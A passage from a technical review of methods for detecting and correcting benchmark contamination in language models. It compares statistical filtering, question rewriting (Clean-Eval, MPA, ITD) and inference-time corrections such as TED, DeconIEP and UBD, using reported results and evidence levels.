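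The basic version is very conservative because it takes the highest p-value. The full method, JECS, estimates how these highest values are distributed among leaked questions and rescales them to keep more clean questions.

In a simulation with four models and a 10% limit on the share of leaked questions, 3.8% of the questions JECS kept had leaked. Simpler combinations of the separate filters exceeded the limit. When the filters kept every question that looked clean for at least one model, 76% of the kept questions had leaked. When they kept only questions that looked clean for all four, 37% had leaked.

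The limit does not set how many clean questions JECS keeps. On passages from arXiv papers, with 16 fine-tuned versions of the same model and a 10% limit, JECS kept 78% to 94% of the clean texts for GPT-NeoX-20B, depending on the leak score, but only 4% to 45% for Pythia-6.9B. If a benchmark had 700 clean questions, keeping 4% would leave 28, and the margin of error on a score would be around 19 points.

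The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The evaluator must know some texts that every tested model trained on, which is difficult for closed models.
- Those texts must resemble the leaked questions. If the models saw the calibration texts many times but a leaked question only once, the question will look clean by comparison.
- For JECS, leaked questions must dominate among the highest p-values, and the proof holds only as the number of questions grows very large. The basic version doesn't need this assumption.
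- "Leaked" means that the question itself was in the training data, so a question with only semantic duplicates there counts as clean.

Liu and colleagues found that the actual leaked share stayed within the limit in all their experiments, but they chose models and texts for which the assumptions roughly held. A detector by Hu, Wang and colleagues limits the opposite error, the share of unseen texts among those identified as training data. *High-Power Training Data Identification with Provable Statistical Guarantees* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) criticises an earlier method that also limits this error, because its guarantee relies on strong assumptions that are easily violated.

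### Access, evidence and comparability

The evidence levels refer to detection, as they did for watermarks and filters.

| Method | Access needed | Measured effect | Evidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with training text | Corpus | Finds long copies but misses most rewordings | 3 |
| Likelihood scores such as Min-K% Prob | Token probabilities | Close to guessing on pre-training text; almost perfect for questions seen at least 64 times | 3 |
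| SERSEM | White-box | AUC of 0.75 to 0.77 on code files | 3 |
| CoDeC | Token probabilities | AUC of 0.999 in its developers' test; right in 71 of 144 cases in an independent one | 3 |
| JECS | Token probabilities and suitable calibration texts | Kept the leaked share below the limit; kept 4% to 94% of clean arXiv texts at a 10% limit | 2 |

Filtering a benchmark with any detector produces a different test, as Chai and colleagues point out. A score on 690 questions can't be compared directly with an older score on all 1,000. If someone has published the older models' answers to each question, the evaluator can recalculate their scores on the same 690. But those models may have trained on some of the questions that are clean for the new one. A fair comparison has to leave out every question that leaked to any of the models, so the usable set tends to shrink as more models are added.

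## Rewriting the questions of an existing benchmark

Evaluators can rewrite leaked questions instead of dropping them, which would shrink the test. They hope that a model that memorised the answer won't recognise the rewritten question, but that a model able to solve the original can still solve it. Rewriting is also cheap, because a language model can do it. For comparison, Sun and colleagues note that GPQA, a set of 448 science questions written by experts, cost over $120,000, or about $270 per question.

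### Keeping the meaning or changing it

A meaning-preserving rewrite asks the same thing in another form, so the original answer still applies. A meaning-changing rewrite asks a new question on the same or a related concept, so it needs a new answer. The model that wrote the question usually supplies that answer. Sun and colleagues illustrate both types with a multiple-choice question from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The correct option is that the Sun influences the formation of waves.

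| Rewrite | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | "Which statement best describes the effect of the Sun on the oceans?" |
| Synonyms | Kept | "Which statement best outlines the impact of the Sun on the oceans?" |
| Syntax | Kept | "The effect of the Sun on the oceans is best described by which statement?" |
| Added context | Kept | A short passage about dawn over the sea, then the original question |
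| Translation | Kept | The question and options in Chinese |
| Reordered options | Kept | The same question, with the correct option moved from A to B |
| Imitation | Changed | "Which statement best describes the role of the Moon on ocean tides?" |
| Extension to analysis | Changed | A question about how sunlight, currents and temperature differences together affect the climate |

### Clean-Eval, MPA and ITD

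Three methods from 2023 and 2024 combine several of these changes. All three papers have a first author named Zhu, but they come from different teams. Their results are now mostly of historical interest because the papers tested models that are long out of date.

*CLEAN-EVAL* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a language model paraphrases each question, translates it into other languages and back, and discards versions whose meaning has changed. From the rest, the method picks the version least similar to the original. In one experiment, the researchers imitated a leak by putting the original test question and its answer in the prompt. With this leak, GPT-3.5 scored 64% on GSM8K when asked the original questions and 51% when asked the rewritten ones. It scored 12% without the leak, so most of the inflation remained after rewriting.

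On some tasks, Clean-Eval also lowered a contaminated model's score below that of an uncontaminated one. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 2 scored 99% after fine-tuning on the test questions and 81% after fine-tuning on other questions. On the rewritten test questions, the contaminated model scored 68%. Its accuracy may have fallen so far because rewording either sentence can change whether one follows from the other.

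Meta probing agents (MPA) make larger changes. In *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the question and the options, and adds unnecessary context and a fifth, wrong option. A program shuffles the options. GPT-4 Turbo then judges whether each rewritten part still tests the same thing and rewrites it again if it doesn't. GPT-4 Turbo's own accuracy fell from 84.4% on the original MMLU questions to 68.9% on the rewritten ones, which Zhu and colleagues took as a sign of contamination.

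They had no uncontaminated version of GPT-4 Turbo to compare with, and a fifth option and irrelevant context can make a question harder for any model. To test for this, they had experts write 30 new reasoning questions, and GPT-4 scored 60% on them both before and after rewriting. But 30 questions are too few to rule out a moderate change in difficulty, and the largest falls in score were on tests of knowledge rather than reasoning.

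Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Decontamination*, rewrite only the questions that a model seems to have memorised. Despite its name, their method, ITD, changes the questions and not how the model answers them. Chai and colleagues use the same name for a different method that keeps the original questions. ITD works as follows:

1. The leak detector Min-K% Prob flags questions that look familiar to the model.
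2. GPT-4 rewrites the flagged questions. For GSM8K, it changes the story, for example from eggs to candies, but keeps the numbers and the calculation. For MMLU, it rewords the question and options but keeps the numbers and important names.
3. The detector checks the new version. If it still looks familiar, GPT-4 rewrites it again, up to three times in total.
4. The evaluator tests the model on the rewritten questions together with those that the detector never flagged.

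Zhu and colleagues tested ITD by training Llama-2-7B on half of each test. They had split the questions so that the original model did equally well on both halves. Accuracy on the unseen half is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the model would have scored on the other half without training on it.

| Questions | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked, original wording | 40.1% | 87.5% |
| Leaked, after ITD | 30.9% | 70.9% |
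| Leaked, with every question rewritten | 28.8% | 61.3% |
| Not leaked | 18.6% | 53.6% |

The paper reports that ITD reduced inflated accuracy by 22.9% on GSM8K and 19.0% on MMLU. These are relative reductions, equal to 9.2 and 16.6 percentage points, and they closed 43% and 49% of the accuracy gap between leaked and unseen questions. The rest of the gap remained partly because the detector flagged only 63% of the leaked GSM8K questions and 79% of the leaked MMLU questions. But even when GPT-4 rewrote every question, about half of the gap on GSM8K remained.

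The rewriting doesn't seem to have made the tests much harder overall. Before training on the leak, Llama 2 scored 12.6% on the original GSM8K questions and 13.3% on the rewritten ones. On MMLU it scored 45.7% and 44.0%.

The effect was smaller on models that nobody had deliberately contaminated. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 75.6% on GSM8K and from 73.3% to 68.4% on MMLU, while Mistral 7B lost 0.3 and 2.8 points, respectively. Without clean versions of these models, we can't tell how much of each drop corrected for contamination. ITD also gives each model a different set of rewritten questions, which makes scores harder to compare.

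### An independent test of 20 rewriting strategies

Sun and colleagues tested these three methods and 17 other strategies on ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They used five benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA and RepliQA, whose questions are about invented people and places. They fine-tuned each model on each benchmark, either mildly or intensively, and had GPT-4o write the new questions.

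The table gives average results on MMLU for fidelity (results that rewriting leaves unchanged) and resistance (results that the leak leaves unchanged).

| Version of MMLU | Fidelity | Resistance, mild contamination | Resistance, intensive contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
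| Clean-Eval | 0.881 | 0.886 | 0.861 |
| ITD | 0.836 | 0.899 | 0.877 |
| MPA | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| Imitation of the question | 0.696 | 0.912 | 0.893 |
| Extension to recall | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |
| Extension to application | 0.658 | 0.942 | 0.930 |
| Extension to analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

The study's version of MMLU has 1,000 questions. Mild contamination changed the results on 118 of them with the original wording and on 99 with MPA, but MPA also changed the clean models' results on 314. Extending the questions to test analysis resisted contamination much better, with only 30 results changed, but it changed 334 of the clean models' results.

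MPA and ITD had significantly higher resistance than the unchanged questions on some benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. None of the 20 strategies did so on all five benchmarks, but Sun and colleagues tested only 12 of them on all five. Of the other eight, four change answer options, alone or along with other changes, and GSM8K and RepliQA have no options. The remaining four change the questions' meaning. They were tested only on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, and had higher resistance than the unchanged questions on both. The paper's published abstract more accurately limits the claim that no strategy succeeded on every benchmark to meaning-preserving strategies.

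The test also simplified some of the methods. Its version of ITD adds context and rewords the question and options, but it has no detection step and doesn't replace the story in a word problem. The ITD result is therefore evidence about this kind of rewording, not the full method.

Resistance can also fall for reasons other than memorisation. The 20,000 ordinary examples mixed in for mild contamination can change a model's answers by themselves. On GSM8K, for instance, Falcon3-10B's accuracy rose by only 0.8 points, but the model got wrong about 11% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Even a rewrite that blocked all memorised answers might therefore have a resistance well below 1. A control model trained on the 20,000 examples without the benchmark would show how many of the changes came from the leak.

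Conversely, very easy questions can make resistance look better than it is. If a clean model answered every new question correctly, a leak could not raise its score, and resistance would be close to 1. Fidelity would equal the model's accuracy on the original questions. The fidelity of about 0.66 on MMLU is a plausible accuracy for models of this size, so easy questions may explain part of the high resistance of the extended versions.

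### The exception on RepliQA

On RepliQA, translating the questions into Chinese raised resistance under mild contamination from 0.709 to 0.966, with a fidelity of 0.962. Translating them into French did almost as well. These results seem to combine high resistance with high fidelity, which Sun and colleagues say no strategy achieved.

However, the high fidelity is nearly guaranteed because a clean model gets almost every question wrong. RepliQA is meant to test whether a model can answer from an accompanying document, but the prompt that Sun and colleagues describe contains only the question, and a clean model cannot know facts about an invented person. Yi-1.5-34B, for example, gained 92.9 percentage points from intensive contamination, so it can't have scored above 7.1% before. If a clean model gets 2% of the questions right in each language, its results can differ on at most 4% of them,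 and fidelity is at least 0.96 however bad the translation is.

The gain in resistance is more meaningful. The contaminated models had learned many of the invented answers in English but apparently couldn't use them when asked in Chinese. But on the other four benchmarks, the Chinese versions had slightly lower resistance than the originals, and fidelity was only 0.74 to 0.80. Abbas and colleagues also found that training on Arabic translations of MMLU questions raised scores on the English originals. Translation may therefore block recall of isolated, invented facts but do little to protect ordinary benchmarks. A fairer test on RepliQA would supply the documents, so a clean model could answer in either language.

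### Why rewording does so little

A model can use what it learned from a leaked question even when the wording changes. Hou and colleagues tested this in reverse by training models on paraphrased GSM8K questions and testing them on the originals. The paraphrases kept all the numbers and the worked solutions. Training on paraphrases instead of the exact questions reduced the measured gap between contaminated and clean models from 0.326 to 0.255 for Llama 2, from 0.315 to 0.221 for Gemma 4, and from 0.213 to 0.191 for Pythia. These reductions are only about 10% to 30%, though some of the remaining gap may reflect chance or ordinary learning.

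*Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports a similar result for models that answer questions about images. Models trained on paraphrased questions had inflated scores on the originals. On test items whose meaning had been changed, accuracy fell from 61% to 49% in one case and from 87% to 57% in another.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* suggests that several partial clues in a reworded question can together trigger recall of a memorised answer. In a word problem, the numbers alone may be enough. This could explain why so much of the inflation on GSM8K remained after ITD, which deliberately keeps the numbers.

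### When the rewrite breaks the question

TruthfulQA includes the question "At what age can you vote?" MPA added a passage about democratic societies before the question and changed it to ask for the minimum voting age "in the United States". The original question doesn't name a country, so its reference answer is wrong for the new version. A model that correctly answers 18 would lose the point, and an evaluator who looked only at the score might take this as a sign of memorisation.

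Even Sun and colleagues' illustration of MPA, a rewritten question about the Sun and the oceans, has two correct answers. The added option, that the Sun affects the ocean's salinity, is meant to be wrong but is true, because sunlight evaporates water and leaves the salt behind.

Meaning-changing rewrites can also alter the difficulty. One ARC-Challenge question asks for the products of a reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide. The version extended to test analysis asks how this reaction compares with other neutralisation reactions, which is much harder. The model that writes the new question may also get the answer wrong. For an MMLU question about whether two actions are morally wrong, GPT-4o wrote a new one asking for the philosophical definition of "moral wrong". GPT-4o's answer was the option about violating a universal law, while a human expert chose the one about fairness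 and justice. Philosophers don't agree on a single definition, so the question probably shouldn't be in a benchmark.

When 30 people checked 1,800 MPA rewrites, they judged 94% equivalent to the original and found that the answer was still correct for 97%. If 3% of the answers are wrong, 30 questions in 1,000 are affected, more than the 19 that MPA protected from the leak in Sun and colleagues' test. Using a second model as a judge doesn't solve this problem. In the MPA paper, weaker judges missed changes in meaning, and GPT-4 Turbo missed some of the subtler ones when a weaker model did the rewriting.

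### Should a good rewrite give the same results?

Fidelity is based on the assumption that a clean model should get the same result on a question before and after a sound rewrite. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, provide evidence that this is too strict. They paraphrased questions from GSM8K, MATH-500, TruthfulQA and the factual test SimpleQA, then removed versions that failed either of two automatic checks for a change in meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs judged that 92% to 98% had the same meaning. The researchers used deterministic decoding so that differences would come from the wording and not from random sampling.

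Across 13 models, rewording the questions usually changed overall accuracy by no more than 5 points, but it changed results on individual questions much more often. On GSM8K, the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across all versions for 3% of questions with GPT-4.1, 11% with Llama 3.1 8B and 18% with the very small Qwen3-0.6B. The highest rate on any benchmark was 23%. Some questions went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the changes largely cancelled out in the overall score.

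A sound paraphrase can therefore have a fidelity well below 1, especially when the model is weak. Sensitivity to wording probably lowers resistance too, because a model that changes its answers when a question is reworded may also change them after a little unrelated training. The percentages don't apply directly to Sun and colleagues' test, which used different models and mostly multiple-choice questions. But a fidelity of 0.9 for synonyms may reflect unstable models more than bad rewrites.

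The same instability can look like contamination. The MPA team treated it as a possible sign of contamination when a model got many questions right in the original wording but wrong after rewriting. In Faghih and colleagues' test, every model's average accuracy was 3 to 6 points lower on the GSM8K paraphrases than on the original wording. Phi-3-mini's fall of 4.2 points after ITD is within this range. GPT-4.1's average accuracy fell from 94.0% to 89.7%, but it was 93.6% when each question was scored by its most common result across the paraphrases. If GPT-4.1 had relied on memorising the exact wording, it should have failed most versions of many questions, which would have lowered the 93.6% figure too. The lower average more likely came from occasional mistakes or a few faulty paraphrases.

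This weakens the case against rewrites with slightly low fidelity, but the existing methods still fall short. Most meaning-preserving rewrites barely raised resistance to contamination, and MPA changed clean models' results on 31% of MMLU questions, which is hard to explain by wording alone. Evaluators could measure fidelity more fairly by finding how often results change between human-checked paraphrases and comparing each rewriting method with that rate. They could also write several versions of each question and average the results, although every version would need checking.

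Nobody seems to have repeated Sun and colleagues' test on larger or newer models. Faghih and colleagues found that larger models are generally more stable, so fidelity might be higher for them, but it is unknown whether resistance would also be higher.

### Access, checking and evidence

Black-box access is enough for all of these methods except ITD, whose detector uses token probabilities.

The main drawback is the time needed for manual checking. If a reviewer needs two minutes per question, checking the 1,319 questions of GSM8K takes about 44 hours and checking the 14,042 of MMLU takes about 470. MMLU also requires reviewers who know law, medicine and dozens of other subjects. At MPA's error rate of 3%, skipping the check would leave about 420 wrong answers in MMLU.

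All the methods in the table reach level 3 because of Sun and colleagues' test. The tests on GPT-4 Turbo, Phi-3 and Mistral don't raise MPA or ITD to level 4, because those tests included no clean model for comparison.

| Rewrite | Measured effect under mild contamination | Main drawback | Evidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, new syntax or typing errors | Almost no change in resistance, except on RepliQA | Does little | 3 |
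| Translation into Chinese | Resistance of 0.966 instead of 0.709 on RepliQA; slightly lower than the original on the other four | Also tests the model's Chinese | 3 |
| Clean-Eval | Resistance of 0.886 instead of 0.882 on MMLU | Does little | 3 |
| ITD | Resistance of 0.899 on MMLU for a simplified version | Different questions for each model | 3 |
| MPA | Resistance of 0.901 on MMLU | Changes 31% of clean results on MMLU | 3 |
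| New questions on the same or a related concept | Resistance of 0.912 to 0.971 on MMLU | Every new answer needs checking, and difficulty changes | 3 |

Rewritten questions can also leak. The ITD team planned to release more than 4,000 rewritten GSM8K entries and 2,500 MMLU ones for others to reuse, which would also make them available for training. Developers can also produce such rewrites themselves and train on them. When the MPA team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on practice questions and MPA rewrites of them, the model's benchmark scores rose by about 2% on average. Evaluators who rely on rewriting therefore have to keep the new versions private or write fresh ones for each test.

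## Suppressing memorised answers in the model being tested

Inference-time methods keep the original benchmark questions and change how the tested model answers them, whereas rewriting a benchmark changes the test for every model, including those that never saw the original. Inference-time methods work only if memorised answers leave a trace in the model's output or internal signals that an evaluator can remove without damaging the model's real ability.

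### Filtering out repeated answers

A model that has memorised a solution tends to write almost the same text every time, even when the evaluator adds randomness to its output. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, used this tendency to design a correction called TED:

1. The evaluator records the model's greedy answer, which takes the most likely token at every step, and then samples 50 answers with some randomness.
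2. TED drops every sample that is within two token edits (insertions, deletions or substitutions) of the greedy answer.
3. It also drops exact duplicates among the remaining samples.
4. The evaluator calculates accuracy from the samples that are left.

Suppose 40 of the 50 samples repeat a memorised correct solution, and three of the other ten are also correct. The ordinary success rate is 43/50 = 86%, but TED discards the 40 repeats and gives 3/10 = 30%. An uncontaminated model may also repeat itself when a question is easy or has only one natural answer, and TED then discards answers that were not memorised.

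In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, a model's success rate rose from 21.9% to 93.0% after it trained on the leaked questions 20 times. TED lowered this to 30.8%, removing about 87% of the inflation. For the model without this training, TED lowered the score only from 21.9% to 20.9%.

TED did much worse in *LNE-Blocking* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2025). The clean Llama 3.1 8B solved 71.9% of GSM8K's word problems, and the most heavily contaminated versions solved 99.5%. With TED, the contaminated versions scored 5.0%. Presumably almost every sample was close to the greedy answer, so few were left to score. Hou and colleagues had also raised the limit for arithmetic from 2 edits to 50, which discards more samples, after looking for a value that suited both of their models.

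TED can also miss a leak. In *No Memorization, No Detection*, Sela (2026) tested CDD, a detector that Dong and colleagues based on the same repetition in a model's answers. On a model with 410 million parameters, CDD clearly beat guessing in only 7 of 27 set-ups, while a simple measure of how predictable the question was to the model did so in 26. CDD never clearly beat guessing when the training data contained just one copy of the leaked questions. The models were tiny and Sela didn't test TED itself, but TED has nothing to filter out if a contaminated model's answers vary normally.

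LNE-Blocking, Hou and colleagues' own method, interrupts the memorised answer instead of filtering it out afterwards. It first measures how certain the model is about each token of its greedy answer. It then has the model answer again with the most likely token blocked at the first few positions. It blocks more positions when the model was more certain, up to four for code and seven for arithmetic. On GSM8K, this lowered the heavily contaminated Llama 3.1's score from 99.3% to 48.8%, while the clean model scored 55.5% with greedy decoding.

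However, blocking also lowered the clean model's score to 47.5%. Evaluators would therefore need to apply it to every model they compare, or the untreated ones would have an advantage.

### Replacing or bypassing parts of the network

With access to the weights, an evaluator can try to disable the parts of the network that produce memorised answers. Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, look for these parts among a model's neurons, the individual values that its feed-forward layers compute. They fine-tune a base model into a contaminated and an uncontaminated version and find the neurons whose values differ most between the two on the leaked questions. They then replace the values of 512 neighbouring neurons at a time with those from the base model, which they call patching, and score the effect on accuracy a:

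C = [a(contaminated) - a_patched(contaminated)] + 1 - [a(uncontaminated) - a_patched(uncontaminated)]

If patching a group lowers the contaminated model's accuracy from 80% to 70% and the uncontaminated model's from 20% to 19%, C is 0.10 + 1 - 0.01 = 1.09. If patching lowers both models' accuracy by ten points, C is only 1.00. Zhu and colleagues keep the top 5,000 neurons, about 1.4% of those in Llama 2 7B. To test another model built on the same base, they run it alongside the base model and copy the base model's values for these "shortcut neurons" into it at every token.

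On leaked GSM8K questions that Llama 2 had seen five times in training, patching lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 30.2%, compared with 18.5% for the base model. Patching changed the accuracy of a version fine-tuned only on ordinary instructions from 20.2% to 21.5%. It also lowered the score of a model that had learned science questions through continued pre-training from 76.8% to 59.3%, compared with 52.8% for a normally trained model.

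Attention bypassing comes from research on why models recite passages from their training data. In each layer, attention lets a token draw information from earlier tokens. Q, K and V are matrices computed from the text, and d is the length of the vectors in K:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) replaced the softmax term in attention with the identity matrix, one layer at a time, so that each token kept only its own row of V in that layer. They tested six models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters. Bypassing attention in a layer near the end greatly reduced recitation and barely changed benchmark scores, while bypassing it in an early layer usually made the model incoherent. Their mathematical analysis suggests that early changes do more harm because later layers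 can amplify them.

The effect was weaker in larger models. Menta and colleagues also measured word-for-word recitation rather than inflated scores, and a model can benefit from a leaked question without reciting anything. Chai and colleagues, by contrast, tried bypassing as a correction for benchmarks.

### How DeconIEP works

Chai and colleagues propose their own correction, DeconIEP, which changes neither the wording of the question nor the model's weights. A language model begins by turning each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and DeconIEP shifts these numbers slightly. It needs a reference model that is less contaminated than the tested one, usually the base model from which someone fine-tuned it. The procedure is:

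1. The evaluator sets aside 400 questions from the benchmark that won't be in the test.
2. A small network called the generator, G, reads the embeddings e(x) of a question x and produces a shift δ(x).
3. The contaminated model answers from the shifted embeddings e(x) + δ(x), and the reference model answers from the original ones.
4. Training adjusts the generator, and nothing else, to bring the two models' output probabilities closer together.
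5. During the test, the trained generator shifts the embeddings of every question before the contaminated model answers.

A formula keeps the shift small:

δ(x) = ζ tanh(G(e(x)))

The function tanh always lies between -1 and 1, so no number in the embedding can change by more than ζ. Chai and colleagues set ζ to 0.001 in their main tests. The generator learns by minimising the average of this loss over the 400 questions:

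L = λ₁ KL(p_con ‖ p_ref) + λ₂ CE(p_con, y_ref)

Here p_con and p_ref are the output probabilities of the contaminated and reference models. The KL divergence is zero when the two match and grows as they become more different. The cross-entropy term, CE, rewards the contaminated model for giving high probability to y_ref, tokens sampled from the reference model. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms.

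Chai and colleagues motivate the first term with a theorem. If the average KL divergence between the treated model and a clean model is ε, their accuracies differ by at most √(ε/2). For example, a divergence of 0.02 limits the gap to 10 percentage points. But training reduces the treated model's distance from the reference model, which may be weaker than a clean version of the tested model. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that DeconIEP recovers the clean score, and Chai and colleagues don't claim that it does.

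### Results on leaked questions

Chai and colleagues use two measures, which others have since adopted in part:

- **Residual contamination** is the absolute difference between the clean model's accuracy and the treated model's accuracy on the leaked questions.
- **Benign utility drop** is the absolute change in the contaminated model's accuracy on an unrelated test when the evaluator applies the treatment.

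They contaminated Llama 3 8B by fine-tuning it on ordinary instructions mixed with three copies of each leaked question. They trained the clean version on the same number of examples, with no leaked questions. To measure the utility drop, they contaminated a model on one benchmark and tested it on the other, in both directions.

| Method | Accuracy on leaked TruthfulQA | Residual contamination | Accuracy on leaked MMLU | Residual contamination | Utility drops |
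|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.474 | – | 0.576 | – | – |
| No treatment | 0.986 | 0.512 | 0.921 | 0.345 | – |
| TED | 0.966 | 0.493 | 0.864 | 0.288 | 0.012 and 0.035 |
| ITD (rewrites suspect questions) | 0.943 | 0.469 | 0.886 | 0.310 | 0.010 and 0.016 |
| Shortcut neurons | 0.818 | 0.345 | 0.690 | 0.114 | 0.057 and 0.190 |
| Attention bypassing | 0.593 | 0.120 | 0.701 | 0.125 | 0.105 and 0.161 |
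| DeconIEP | 0.536 | 0.062 | 0.741 | 0.165 | 0.031 and 0.041 |

DeconIEP removed 88% of the score inflation on TruthfulQA but only 52% on MMLU. Shortcut-neuron patching and attention bypassing both got closer to the clean score on MMLU, but they did far more damage than DeconIEP on the unrelated test. TED and ITD did little damage but left most of the inflation in place.

The TruthfulQA accuracies appear to come from about 209 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points. DeconIEP's lead over the two weakest methods is much too large to be chance, but its lead over attention bypassing is only 12 questions.

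DeconIEP was less consistent on other models. On leaked TruthfulQA questions, it lowered a contaminated Mistral model's score from 0.976 to 0.533, still above the clean version's 0.287. With five copies of each question, it left Qwen2.5 at 0.790, compared with 0.555 for the clean version, and patching and bypassing both did better.

The choice of ζ also makes a large difference. For the Llama model on MMLU, raising ζ from 0.001 to 0.003 reduced residual contamination from 0.165 to 0.034 but increased the utility drop from 0.041 to 0.070. Chai and colleagues could measure this trade-off because they had a clean model. An evaluator without one gets a different corrected score for each value of ζ and can't tell which is right.

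### Correcting a model with copies of itself

Uncertainty-Based Decontamination (UBD) works without a clean model or a reference. In *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*, Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026) reason that memorisation depends partly on when a question appears in training, so they train five copies of the contaminated model on the same data in different orders. All five copies should give the right answer to an easy question a high probability, but only some should do so for a hard question that was memorised.

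Let p be the probability that the tested copy gives the correct option, and σ the standard deviation of that probability across the five copies. UBD multiplies p by

α = 1 - 2σ

and shares the probability it removes among the other options in proportion to their size. A threshold can restrict the correction to questions where p is high, for example at least 0.5.

Suppose three copies give the correct option a probability of 0.9 and two give it 0.1. Then σ is about 0.39 and α is about 0.22, and the correction lowers a confident copy's probability for the correct option from 0.9 to 0.19. If that copy gave its second choice 0.06, the correction raises this to 0.48, so the corrected answer is wrong. On an easy question where all five copies give the correct option 0.9, σ is zero and nothing changes.

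The correction uses the answer key and only lowers the probability of the right option, so it can turn a right answer into a wrong one but never the reverse. Any disagreement between copies that is unrelated to a leak can therefore only reduce the score.

Sun, Zhan and Gales tested UBD on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and MATH-MCQA, a multiple-choice version of MATH. They split each benchmark in half and trained the contaminated model on one half and the clean model on the other, so both were trained on the format. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.2 3B without a threshold. The clean model's score is for the half used to train the contaminated model.

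| Version | MMLU-Pro, leaked half | MMLU-Pro, unleaked half | MATH-MCQA, leaked half | MATH-MCQA, unleaked half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 43.4% | – | 55.3% | – |
| Contaminated, no treatment | 60.6% | 42.2% | 77.4% | 54.6% |
| DeconIEP | 42.7% | 32.0% | 59.2% | 43.6% |
| UBD, corrected outputs | 43.7% | 30.0% | 56.8% | 36.1% |
| UBD, retrained model | 52.1% | 33.3% | 65.3% | 47.8% |

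On the leaked half, correcting the outputs brought accuracy to within 1.5 points of the clean model's. It also brought the probability of the right option on individual questions closer to the clean model's, with the average difference on MMLU-Pro falling from 0.231 to 0.148. DeconIEP reduced this difference only to 0.219, even though its accuracy was less than a point from the clean model's.

UBD lowered accuracy on the unleaked half by 12 points on MMLU-Pro and by more than 18 on MATH-MCQA. These results are hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that UBD preserves performance on uncontaminated data. With a threshold of 0.5, the loss on MMLU-Pro fell to about 6 points, but accuracy on the leaked half was then 8 points too high.

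### Retraining a model to forget

UBD, in the last row of the table, is a form of unlearning, or further training to remove the influence of particular data from a model. It fine-tunes the contaminated model to reproduce the corrected probabilities for every question in the benchmark. This removed only about half of the inflation on both benchmarks.

More general research on unlearning suggests two further problems. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and Khatua, 2026) studied requests to stop a model from reproducing a song or a book. The first problem is that the person making the request often doesn't know which documents, quotations or near-copies in the training data the model relies on. The second is that it is hard to suppress only the requested work. Choosing the texts to forget with ordinary search didn't achieve this. Using passages from the work itself stopped nearly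 all the requested recitation but also suppressed other texts and reduced some models' general ability. An evaluator has the test questions, but not the reworded copies and similar exercises that may have taught the model the answers.

It is also hard to confirm that a model has forgotten something. According to Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, existing tests don't include attempts to force the supposedly forgotten information out of the model, or harmless questions close to the forgotten material. For a benchmark, those neighbouring questions matter most, because they test the ability that the score is supposed to measure.

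### Does the correction erase real improvement?

Most developers fine-tune a model to make it better than its base, so pulling its answers back towards the base could remove real learning along with the memorised answers. The utility drop may not reveal this, because a correction can preserve the model's score on an unrelated test of general knowledge and still undo an improvement in mathematics.

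Unleaked questions from the same benchmark are a better check. In the tests by Sun, Zhan and Gales, DeconIEP lowered scores on these questions by between 9.8 and 11.0 points for both models and both benchmarks. For Llama on MMLU-Pro, the average over the leaked and unleaked halves was 51.4% before treatment and 37.4% after. If the leak had no effect on the unleaked half, the correct figure was about 42.8%, so DeconIEP turned a score about 9 points too high into one about 5 points too low.

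Chai and colleagues' own results show a similar loss but can be interpreted differently. Training on leaked MMLU questions raised their Llama model's accuracy on other MMLU questions from 0.549 to 0.669, and DeconIEP brought it back to 0.536. They count this gain as domain-level contamination, but it could also be ordinary learning, as in the dispute over soft contamination. On TruthfulQA, training on leaked questions raised accuracy on unseen questions from 0.452 to 0.928. A gain that large looks more like a learned pattern in the answer options than a better grasp of the facts, so removing it seems right.

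Zhu and colleagues report evidence for and against patching shortcut neurons. They trained Llama 2 on GSM8K's official practice questions, which is legitimate, and its accuracy on the test questions rose from 18.5% to 35.0%. Patching then lowered it to 28.5%, so the model kept 10 of the 16.5 points it had gained. They attribute the lost points to familiarity with the format. But the model had also gained 8 points on a separate set of mathematics problems, so at least part of the improvement was real.

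Patching also preserved most of the ability of MetaMath-Mistral-7B, a public model fine-tuned for mathematics. Its GSM8K score fell from 70.8% to 67.6%, still far above the 40.0% that Zhu and colleagues measured for the Mistral base model on half of the test. Replacing about 1% of the neurons' values therefore did not return the model to its base model's performance.

The objection therefore seems strongest against DeconIEP, which trains the whole output to match the reference. But UBD, which uses no reference, lost even more accuracy on unleaked questions, so removing the reference isn't enough to avoid the problem. A more direct test would be to train a model on plenty of unrelated mathematics, confirm on new problems that it has improved, and then apply the correction with the older model as the reference. A sound method should leave the score almost unchanged.

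### Access, cost and evidence

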